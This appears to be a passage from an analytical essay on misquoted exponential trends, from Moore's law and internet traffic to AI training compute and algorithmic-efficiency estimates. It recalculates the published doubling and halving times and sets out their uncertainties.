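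Performance is harder to measure than transistor counts, and estimates of its growth do not support the 18-month figure well. Tweney, in *Does Moore's Law still hold true?*, summarises Tuomi's finding that processor power had doubled only about every three years since 1965. That would mean performance grew more slowly than transistor counts, whereas House reasoned that it would grow faster. By the end of 2004, according to Microprocessor Report, Intel was retreating from higher clock speeds while still adding transistors, so one source of the extra performance was running out.

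Tuomi goes further than the newsletter and argues that no common version of Moore's law ever accurately described the industry. The difference between the two verdicts depends partly on how much error is acceptable. The 24-month version is off by a factor of 3 to 16 for the 2004 processors. That is a large error for a product planner, but over 39 years it amounts to only two to four doublings out of more than twenty.

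Sources also disagree about why the trend lasted. In the 1997 interview, Moore called it partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew the pace they had to match and spent enough to keep up. Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry and attributes the trend to unusual economic conditions. If Moore is right, the law is a poor guide to how long other exponential trends will last, unless a whole industry plans around those too.

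### Four kinds of misquotation

Errors crept into accounts of Moore's law gradually. Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, popularized the law in two magazine articles in 1977. He reprinted Moore's 1975 graph but labeled it as showing circuit complexity in general. Moore had plotted only the most complex chips, and had left 1965 to 1968 empty because no product in those years came near the limit. Readers saw an unbroken trend for all chips. Later writers restated the law in terms of speed instead of the number of components, and then in terms of value for money.

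The changes fall into four kinds, which also occur in quotations of AI trends.

| Kind of misquotation | Example from Moore's law | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted quantity: the rate belongs to something else | Computer performance in place of components per chip | The date may be too early or too late, depending on how fast the other quantity really grows |
| Outdated figure: the rate was right for an earlier period | Yearly doubling, quoted decades after 1975 | Too early a date if growth has slowed, too late if it has sped up |
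| Dropped range: the number survives without its uncertainty | A "law" in place of a rate Moore called "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term | The central date stays the same but looks too certain |
| Overgeneralised result: a narrow finding becomes a rule | Chips at minimum cost become all of information technology | The forecast has no measurement behind it for its own subject |

A single sentence can contain several of these errors. The Scientific American interviewer introduced Moore's law as computer power doubling each year, which gets the quantity wrong and uses a rate Moore had abandoned 22 years earlier. eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing* credits Moore's 1965 article with the idea that processing power doubles every 18 months, but both the quantity and the rate are wrong for 1965.

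A dropped range differs from the other three because the figure itself remains correct. It is also the easiest to overlook, since a reader who checks the figure against its source will find that they match. In Moore's case, the source gave no numerical range, only a verbal caution about the years further ahead. Leaving out that caution still mattered, because the rate changed as soon as those ten years were over.

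When two quantities move together for a while, it can be hard to notice that a writer has substituted one for the other. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, chips gained both transistors and speed, so readers had little reason to ask which one a writer meant until clock speeds stalled and the difference became important.

### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, observes that people invoke Moore's law to explain almost anything in high technology, including the rapid growth of internet use in the late 1990s. Executives, journalists and officials also misquoted the doubling time of internet traffic, repeating that it doubled every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce included the claim in its April 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. At that pace, traffic would double 3.65 times a year and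 grow 12.6-fold.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, collected what data they could from network operators and institutions. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they estimated growth at about 100% a year, or one doubling annually. They extended the estimates in *Internet Growth: Is There a "Moore's Law" for Data Traffic?* (2001). Their figures for traffic on the main US networks, or backbones, follow.

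| End of year | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, traffic doubled about 6.5 times, or once every 112 days. The popular figure was roughly right for those two years, when the web first reached a mass public. The 1994 number covers only the government-funded backbone, so part of the increase may come from counting more networks. From the end of 1996 to the end of 2000, traffic doubled only about four times, or once every 11 to 13 months.

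The 100-day claim was above all an outdated figure. Odlyzko later traced its persistence mainly to UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom, whose executives kept citing growth of this size after 1996. Listeners mistook some of the executives' statements about the capacity of UUNet's network for statements about traffic. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic when a company builds ahead of demand. Listeners also applied one carrier's figures to the whole internet. Coffman and Odlyzko gave a low and a high estimate for most years, but the 100-day claim circulated as a single number.

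Carriers and their investors used growth figures of this size to justify new long-distance fibre networks. Over the four years from the end of 1996, a doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by about 25,000. The actual yearly doubling multiplied it by 16, so a network planned for the higher figure had little chance of paying for itself. In September 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. The misquoted rate cannot explain all of the unused fibre. Companies sensibly lay spare strands because digging the trench is the expensive part, and several of them built along the same routes to win the same customers.

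A short calculation could have exposed the error at the time. If the 1,500 terabytes a month of late 1996 had grown 25,000-fold, US backbones would have carried 37.5 million terabytes a month at the end of 2000, or about 310 gigabytes for each of the country's roughly 120 million internet users. Most households connected through a telephone modem, and a 56-kilobit-per-second modem running continuously transfers about 18 gigabytes a month. The average user would have had to receive about 17 times as much data as such a modem could carry.

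The same 100-day figure later reappeared in claims about the computing power that AI uses.

### When would computers match the brain?

Three well-known forecasts from around 2000 used the growth of computing power to predict when hardware would become comparable to the human brain. Like the calculation in the first section, each combines an estimate of the brain's computing power, a starting level, and a doubling time.

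The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that processor speed doubles every 18 months under Moore's law, and added that recent data suggested 12 months. Moore's law actually describes the number of components on a chip, and Moore had disowned the 18-month figure the year before. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. He estimated that human-level intelligence would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and concluded that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

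In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He compared the retina's image processing with computer programs that do similar work, then scaled up by the size of the brain. He took the rate of growth from his own record of computers and their prices, not from Moore's law. He reported a doubling time of two years for the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s.

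In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil correctly quoted Moore's transistor figure as a doubling every 24 months. He then assumed that circuits also double in speed in that time, so that computing power quadruples in 24 months and doubles in 12. House reasoned similarly, but Kurzweil assumed a much larger contribution from speed, half a doubling a year instead of a sixth. Kurzweil also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

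The table shows the dates recalculated with each version of Moore's law, assuming a constant doubling time in each calculation. Moravec's dates start from 1,000 MIPS at the end of 1997, roughly the speed of a good desktop computer at the time. Kurzweil's start from a billion calculations a second for $1,000 in early 2001. Both starting values are round figures.

| Forecast | Doublings needed | Date published | At 12 months | At 18 months | At 24 months |
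|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower estimate | 6.1 | 2004–2008 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Bostrom, higher estimate | 16.0 | 2015–2024 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Moravec | 16.6 | 2020s | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| Kurzweil | 24.3 | 2023 | 2025 | 2038 | 2050 |

Going from a 12-month to a 24-month doubling time adds one year for every doubling needed. This moves Bostrom's lower estimate six years later and Kurzweil's 24 years later. For Kurzweil, the choice of doubling time matters more than a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power. If he had underestimated it by a factor of a thousand, that would add ten doublings, or ten years at his 12-month pace.

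Bostrom's forecast depends about equally on the estimate of the brain's computing power and on the doubling time. His lower and higher estimates of the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, which shifts the forecast by 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. For the higher estimate, changing the doubling time from 12 to 24 months shifts it by 16 years. Bostrom showed both sources of uncertainty by giving a range of dates for each estimate, although his slowest doubling rate was still faster than Moore's own.

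Supercomputers reached both of Bostrom's hardware thresholds within the date ranges he gave. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 floating-point operations a second in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018. The implied doubling time from the end of 1997 is about 15 months, shorter than the 24 months of Moore's revision.

Better chips explain only part of that pace. Supercomputer builders also put many more processors into each machine, and governments paid for them. Bostrom's doubling times of 12 to 18 months misstated Moore's law but were close to right for supercomputers. They would have been less accurate for the desktop machines in Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, because a buyer with a fixed $1,000 cannot make up for slower progress in chips by buying more of them.

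## Training compute and the choice of years

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5-fold growth per year. Forecasters and policy researchers still repeat this figure. Epoch AI's current estimate is a doubling every 5.2 months. The two figures differ mostly because the analysts included different years and systems.

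### The fifteen systems of 2018

OpenAI plotted 15 systems. The best-known early one is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 whose success set off the boom in deep learning. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in October and December 2017. OpenAI chose results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Where possible, it counted the operations in the model. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three.

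*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 320,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.3 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so these two systems alone almost reproduce the published rate. A threefold error in either estimate would change the doubling time only to 3.1 or 3.7 months.

OpenAI later corrected its introduction. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, which would have yielded only 12-fold growth. The revised text gives 3.4 months for AI and two years for Moore's law, which lowers the latter's growth to 7-fold, and OpenAI attached a correction note to the comparison. The larger error was the 18-month figure, which Moore had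 disowned two decades earlier.

### Refitting the 2018 trend

OpenAI showed its calculations for 11 of the 15 systems, and Carey gives a figure for a twelfth, AlphaGo Zero. The table is based on a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these 12 compute figures, with each system dated by the month its paper appeared.

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.3 months |
| Without AlexNet | 2.9 months |
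| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 months |
| Only the eight from 2012 to 2015 | 5.7 months |

Removing one system at either end changes the rate by about a tenth, but ending the measurement window two years earlier changes it much more, to a doubling every 5.7 months. That estimate is weak because the eight early systems scatter so widely that their 95% range includes zero growth. Still, it shows that the fast rate depended on 2016 and 2017, when, by OpenAI's account, new methods and specialized chips let researchers spread training over far more hardware. The fit to all 12 systems also has a wide 95% range, 2.3 to 5.4 months, as expected from a short window with few points. OpenAI gave no range for its 3.4 months.

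AlphaGo Zero also used about 12 times as much training compute as the trend line through all 12 systems would give for its date. Anyone who treated it as a typical point on the trend would have overestimated training compute over the next few years.

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's plot and found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. The largest new run Lyzhov found was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Staying on the trend line would have required a run about 100 times larger, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

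Comparing one record with the next exaggerates the slowdown, because the earlier record was so far above the line. The next table avoids this problem by starting every comparison at AlexNet. The GPT-3 figure comes from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), and the GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 figures come from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post whose GPT-4.5 estimate is tentative.

| Last system | Release | Compute relative to AlexNet | Average doubling time since AlexNet |
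|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 320,000x | 3.3 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 630,000x | 4.8 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 40 million x | 5.0 months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 600 million x | 5.1 months |

The average doubling time for training compute is about five months when the window extends past AlphaGo Zero. Growth was fast before 2018, paused, and sped up again after GPT-3.

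### Three eras and two trends

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems released since 1952, about eight times as many as OpenAI had plotted. They divided the history into three eras:

| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
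| Deep learning, 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The last two eras overlap. In the researchers' view, a few companies began training models with far larger budgets than anyone else in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. These models formed a separate trend that began about 100 times higher and grew more slowly. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the first doubling time, which the abstract rounds to 20 months and the conclusion gives as 18.

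To find out why their rate differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their data over OpenAI's period and over the years after it. Doubling times are in months, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
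| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), from September 2015 |

OpenAI's estimate was about right for the years it studied, since a dataset with twice as many systems still gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for that period. But the range extends to 6.2 months, so the 2018 data were already compatible with the slower rate researchers found later.

In the column for all models, growth looks slower over the whole decade than in either half. This can happen because the line fitted to the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, while the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The compute-heavy Go programs probably pulled up the end of the first line, and the later data include many more ordinary models. A forecaster who fitted only one half would have got a faster rate and a misleading starting level.

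To explain the discrepancy, Sevilla and colleagues considered that either a single trend had slowed after 2017 or OpenAI had mixed two trends that grow at different rates. They preferred the second explanation because it fitted the years after 2017 better. They admitted that they had first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that selected them. Moving the threshold made little difference to the large-scale doubling time, which stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months.

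They also fitted only the models that set a new record for compute. The training compute of these models doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, or every 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero slowed this trend but sped up OpenAI's, because an unusually high point makes growth look slower near the beginning of a window and faster near the end.

### The rate since 2022

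The separate, slower trend for large models did not last. The trend line was at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, and doubling every 9.9 months would have brought it to about 2 × 10^24 by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used about ten times as much. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise in a small sample, and had also suggested possible temporary causes, such as the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022.

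Epoch AI, which has continued this work, revised the estimate in May 2024 using three times as much data. *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives growth of 4 to 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. The rate was similar for notable models in general, the ten largest models at any time, large language models, and the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is better evidence than another single trend estimate would be, because the 2018 and 2022 results both depended heavily on how the researchers grouped models. Epoch AI's current figure of 5 times a year since 2020 is at the upper end of the 2024 range.

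The current doubling time of 5.2 months is outside the 95% range of 7.7 to 17.1 months for large-scale models in 2022, but inside the range for regular-scale ones. A reader forecasting the frontier in 2022 would reasonably have picked the large-scale figure, but the regular-scale figure would have been more accurate.

### How long could the trend last?

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey asked when the largest experiments would become unaffordable. Carey used the original 3.5-month doubling time, at which compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of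 US output.

| Spending limit | Carey's result at 3.5 months | Recalculated at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 6.4–9.4 years |
| $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 8.3–12.2 years |

Specialized hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add 3.4 to 4.2 years to Carey's results. Carey therefore concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that growth might slow sooner. The doubling time matters more here than in a plain extrapolation, because falling computing prices offset a larger share of the growth when growth is slower. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.5 to 6 months, a factor of 1.7, doubles the time to the limit when prices fall quickly.

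Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware. Carey called this bold because only a government could afford it by the end of those five years. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 140,000. GPT-4, released near the end of that period, used about 120 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

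Carey also forecast that, if the trend held, an experiment would within 3.5 years, or by around the end of 2021, use as much compute as simulating a human brain for 18 years. Carey's middle estimate of that compute was about 7 million petaflop/s-days. If *Slowdown After 2028* is right, the models that developers trained in 2024 used about half that amount.

Brockman cited this fast growth as a reason to take the possibility of near-term human-level AI seriously. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that one could just as easily draw the opposite conclusion from the data. Garfinkel also rounded the doubling time to three months, which raises the implied yearly growth from 11.5-fold to 16-fold.

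### When one training run would cost the whole economy

Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the 3.4-month doubling trend until the implied costs became absurd. They priced computation at about $450 per petaflop/s-day on Google's cloud. The trend implied a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, costing more than $450 million. The cost of a run would then pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, the Apollo programme's yearly budget scaled to today's economy ($450 billion) in October 2024, and the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States in June 2026.

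They offered this as evidence that the trend had to break, not as a forecast. They argued that nobody would spend such sums, so the break had to come within two to three years, if it had not already. They reached a similar conclusion from the supply of processors. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every processor in every cloud data centre for three years. Their estimate of the number of processors was rough, but a tenfold error would move that date by only one year.

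The argument was sound for the 3.4-month trend, and later events have supported it. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that all US investment in AI data centres, computing hardware and networking came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If the old trend had continued, a single training run a few months later would have cost more than a hundred times that share.

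But the trend had already ended when Lohn and Musser showed that it could not last. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". They also reported that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies an average doubling time of 4.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 140-million-fold. They did note that GPT-3 fell below the trend line, using 3,640 petaflop/s-days when the trend predicted about 20,000 for its release date.

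The next table repeats their calculation with a six-month doubling time, starting from GPT-3 and their price of $1.65 million for training it. It keeps their assumption that GDP grows 3% a year.

| Compute per dollar | Cost reaches US GDP at 3.4 months | At 6 months, starting from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | June 2026 | 2032 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 | 2034 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 | 2036 |

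In the first row, starting from GPT-3 instead of the trend line accounts for only about eight months of the delay. The slower rate accounts for the other five years or so, and it also gives computing prices more time to fall. Lohn and Musser found that cheaper computing would extend the trend by at most 11 months, but with a six-month doubling time it extends the trend by about four years.

Their argument against continued growth is weaker at the slower rate. A six-month doubling cannot go on forever either, but their reasoning does not show that it had to stop in the early 2020s. This affects their policy advice, since they urged governments to put more weight on attracting researchers than on buying computing power partly because they expected growth in compute to slow soon. They expected a gradual slowdown rather than a stop, and growth did slow compared with the 3.4-month trend. But compute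 has still grown 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a lot of growth was still affordable.

The old rate also influenced later forecasts. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* lowers the measured growth rate of training costs to predict the cost of a future transformative AI system, partly because of Lohn and Musser's reasoning. A limit on spending is a good reason to expect slower growth eventually, but Lohn and Musser's dates assume that costs double every 3.4 months, so they give little guidance on how much to reduce a rate that is already slower.

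By 2024 some policy researchers had moved to newer figures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) used doubling times of six months for training compute in general, seven months for the largest models and ten months for their cost. It still called the growth unsustainable. It also wrote that compute had risen ten-billionfold between 2010 and 2022, which would require a doubling every 4.3 months. Doubling every six months would have produced a rise of about 17-millionfold. CNAS probably got the larger figure by comparing ordinary models in 2010 with the very largest in 2022.

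### "Doubling every 100 days"

Later texts seem to have applied the 2018 rate to all of AI. Ammanath (2024) wrote in *How to manage AI's energy demand*, an April article for the World Economic Forum, that the computational power needed to sustain AI's rise "is doubling roughly every 100 days". The World Economic Forum (2024) repeated the claim in a July article on energy. Neither article gives a source for it. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2022) had earlier given the same doubling time, also without a reference, in the survey *Intelligent Computing*, and added that the computing power AI requires would grow more than a millionfold in five years.

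The 100-day figure most likely comes from OpenAI's post, which gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or 103 days. Of the estimates above, those close to 103 days cover only the years up to 2017. Doubling every 100 days produces about 314,000-fold growth in five years, close to the 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI had reported for the five years after AlexNet, but less than a third of the million-fold growth that Zhu and colleagues projected. Still, no document links the two figures, and a writer could have borrowed the phrase from the old claim about internet traffic. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares the internet's supposed 100-day doubling with the 3.4-month figure, for which it still cites OpenAI's 2018 post.

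If OpenAI's post is the source, the claim uses an outdated figure and applies it to the wrong quantity. OpenAI measured the compute used to train individual, unusually large models, and said that this differs greatly from total compute. Ammanath's claim is about total compute, most of which is not used for training. The same article attributes 80% of AI's environmental footprint to running models after training.

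Measurements of total or installed computing power give much longer doubling times:

- Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. In 2023, when growth was exceptionally fast, it rose about sixfold, still only half of what a 100-day doubling implies.
- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also gives nine months, for the performance of the leading machines between 2019 and 2025.
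- The largest single data centre has doubled in capacity every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.
- OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's own computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 7.4 months.

Spending on compute has grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at 4 times a year for Anthropic, or a doubling every 6 months, and 3 times a year for OpenAI, or a doubling every 7.5 months.

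Ammanath also writes that the energy needed to run AI tasks is growing by 26% to 36% a year, which makes the claim hard to believe. If computing power doubled every 100 days, it would grow 12.6-fold a year, and the energy used per operation would have to fall by a factor of nine to ten every year to keep energy growth within that range.

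## Algorithmic efficiency and its competing estimates

Analysts can count training compute, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute a newer system needs to match an older one's performance. Published halving times for the compute needed range from about two months to sixteen, mostly because analysts differ in what they hold fixed and which improvements they include.

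### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown used the most direct method, re-implementing and training open-source image classifiers from the years after AlexNet to measure how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. That is 5.5 halvings in a little over seven years, or one about every 16 months. Cotra later drew on this figure in Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive.

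Retraining gives a clean comparison because the same people run every system in the same way, but the estimate depends heavily on the task. Hernandez and Brown also compared two translation systems, a result that Ho and colleagues quote. A 2017 transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system. Compute requirements therefore halved 5.9 times in about three years, or once every six months.

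Erdil and Besiroglu re-examined image classification in 2022 with a different method. They fitted a statistical model to published results to estimate how performance depends on compute, data and date. Their halving time was nine months, slightly more than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure for the same field. One possible reason is that Hernandez and Brown held performance at AlexNet's level, which was long out of date by 2019. Innovations that mainly help larger and more accurate models would barely reduce the compute needed to reach that level.

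### The eight-month estimate for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers, of which 231 came with enough information to use, and kept at most three from any one paper. They measured performance by the loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text, on three standard datasets. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how the loss L falls as a developer adds parameters (N) and training data (D):

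L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that a year of algorithmic progress reduces the loss as much as a fixed percentage increase in N and D would. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the yearly gains in parameter efficiency and data efficiency multiply to give the gain in compute efficiency.

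In their preferred version, the data term of the loss is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.030, and it falls by a further 3.8% each year. A year of progress therefore lowers the data term as much as multiplying the data by e^(0.038/0.030), or about 3.6, so the data requirement halves every 6.6 months. The estimated gain in parameter efficiency is close to zero, so nearly all of the estimated progress comes from data efficiency. The published median halving time for compute is 6.1 months.

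The halving time depends on the ratio of two small numbers, and neither is known precisely. Their 90% intervals are 0.020 to 0.050 for the effect of data and 0.017 to 0.082 for the effect of time. Pairing the lowest data effect with the highest time effect gives a halving time of 2 months, and the reverse pairing gives 24 months.

Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Ho and colleagues counted each piece of training text once, even if a model trained on it repeatedly. When they counted every repetition, the median fell to 3.0 months, and to 1.7 months when they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper did not report the number. A simple check gave longer times. Comparing two older models with later ones that matched their performance, they found that the compute required had halved every 11.7 months in one case and every 16.6 months in the other. They put little weight on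 this check because few models matched and the result depends on the performance level chosen. The familiar "about eight months" comes from pooling the estimates of many versions of the statistical model, which gives a median of 7.5 months.

### How 5 to 14 months became 2 to 22

The abstract of the first version, which Ho and colleagues released in March 2024, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the version they presented later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. An appendix compares the two versions. The table shows medians in months, with what appear to be 95% intervals in both rows.

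| Version | Preferred model | Many models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) |

Most of the change comes from the two abstracts reporting different intervals. The first abstract gave the preferred model's interval, which is calculated on the assumption that the model has the right form. The later abstract gives the pooled interval, which also reflects disagreement between models. The pooled interval was already wide in the first version, and it widened further because Ho and colleagues pooled one fit from each model structure instead of the ten best-scoring fits. They also corrected errors in the data, which they say changed the results by much less than the existing uncertainty.

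The move from 95% to 90% makes the widening look smaller than it is, since a 90% interval is always narrower. The NeurIPS paper labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95% in the main text but as 90% in the abstract and an appendix. The appendix figure of 0.9 to 24.6 for the same estimate suggests 90% is correct.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's own page about the research still gave the narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. With training compute growing 5x a year, the new interval widens the range for the doubling time of effective compute from 2.5–3.8 months to 1.3–4.2 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, with good reason, because halving the compute required every 1.7 months would cut it 130-fold in a year. The slower values are more plausible, and a forecaster who still uses 14 months as the upper limit excludes many of them.

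### When better algorithms go with larger or smaller runs

Pooling models does not remove a bias they all share. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose the size of a training run after learning from smaller experiments how good their algorithms are. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year.

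If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most training data, their models do well for both reasons. The dataset records the amount of training data but not the quality of the algorithms, so the fit attributes too much of the performance to data and understates algorithmic progress. If a developer with better algorithms instead decides that it can win with a smaller training run, the fit underestimates the value of data and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds both scenarios plausible and does not choose between them.

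To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. In the simulation, the data requirement halved every 18 months. The standard fit gave a halving time of 50 months when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 9 months when it was −0.5. Stronger correlations produced errors of up to about a factor of four. The size of these errors depends on how much algorithms differ between developers in the same year, which Whitfill had to assume.

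Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the bias. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is the effect of time divided by this exponent, their estimated rate could be nine times too high. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data, and Whitfill agrees that many things other than selection could explain it.

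A ninefold error in the rate looks too large. It would lengthen an eight-month halving time to six years, which implies less than a threefold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Experiments have found bigger gains than that even in very small models.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and compared them with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the transformer. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the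 total stayed below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then varied the size of the models and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. At the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data named after a 2022 DeepMind model, contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. The remaining innovations contribute a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold.

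Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, so their 352-fold estimate of the transformer's gain rests on a long extrapolation. They also warn that it is sensitive to how they measured the LSTM. Ho and colleagues' statistical model gives the transformer only an 8.4-fold gain at a similar scale, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 19.5. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain, but that appears to be Hernandez and Brown's translation result, which Ho and colleagues quoted.

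Gundlach and colleagues also make the two totals look closer than they are. They describe both as covering 2012 to 2023 and report a remaining gap of 6.5-fold. But Ho and colleagues calculated their 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023. With a halving every eight months, the gain over the full eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold. Comparing rates avoids this problem. Gundlach and colleagues' total is equivalent to 2.1x a year, or a halving every 11 months, compared with every eight months for Ho and colleagues.

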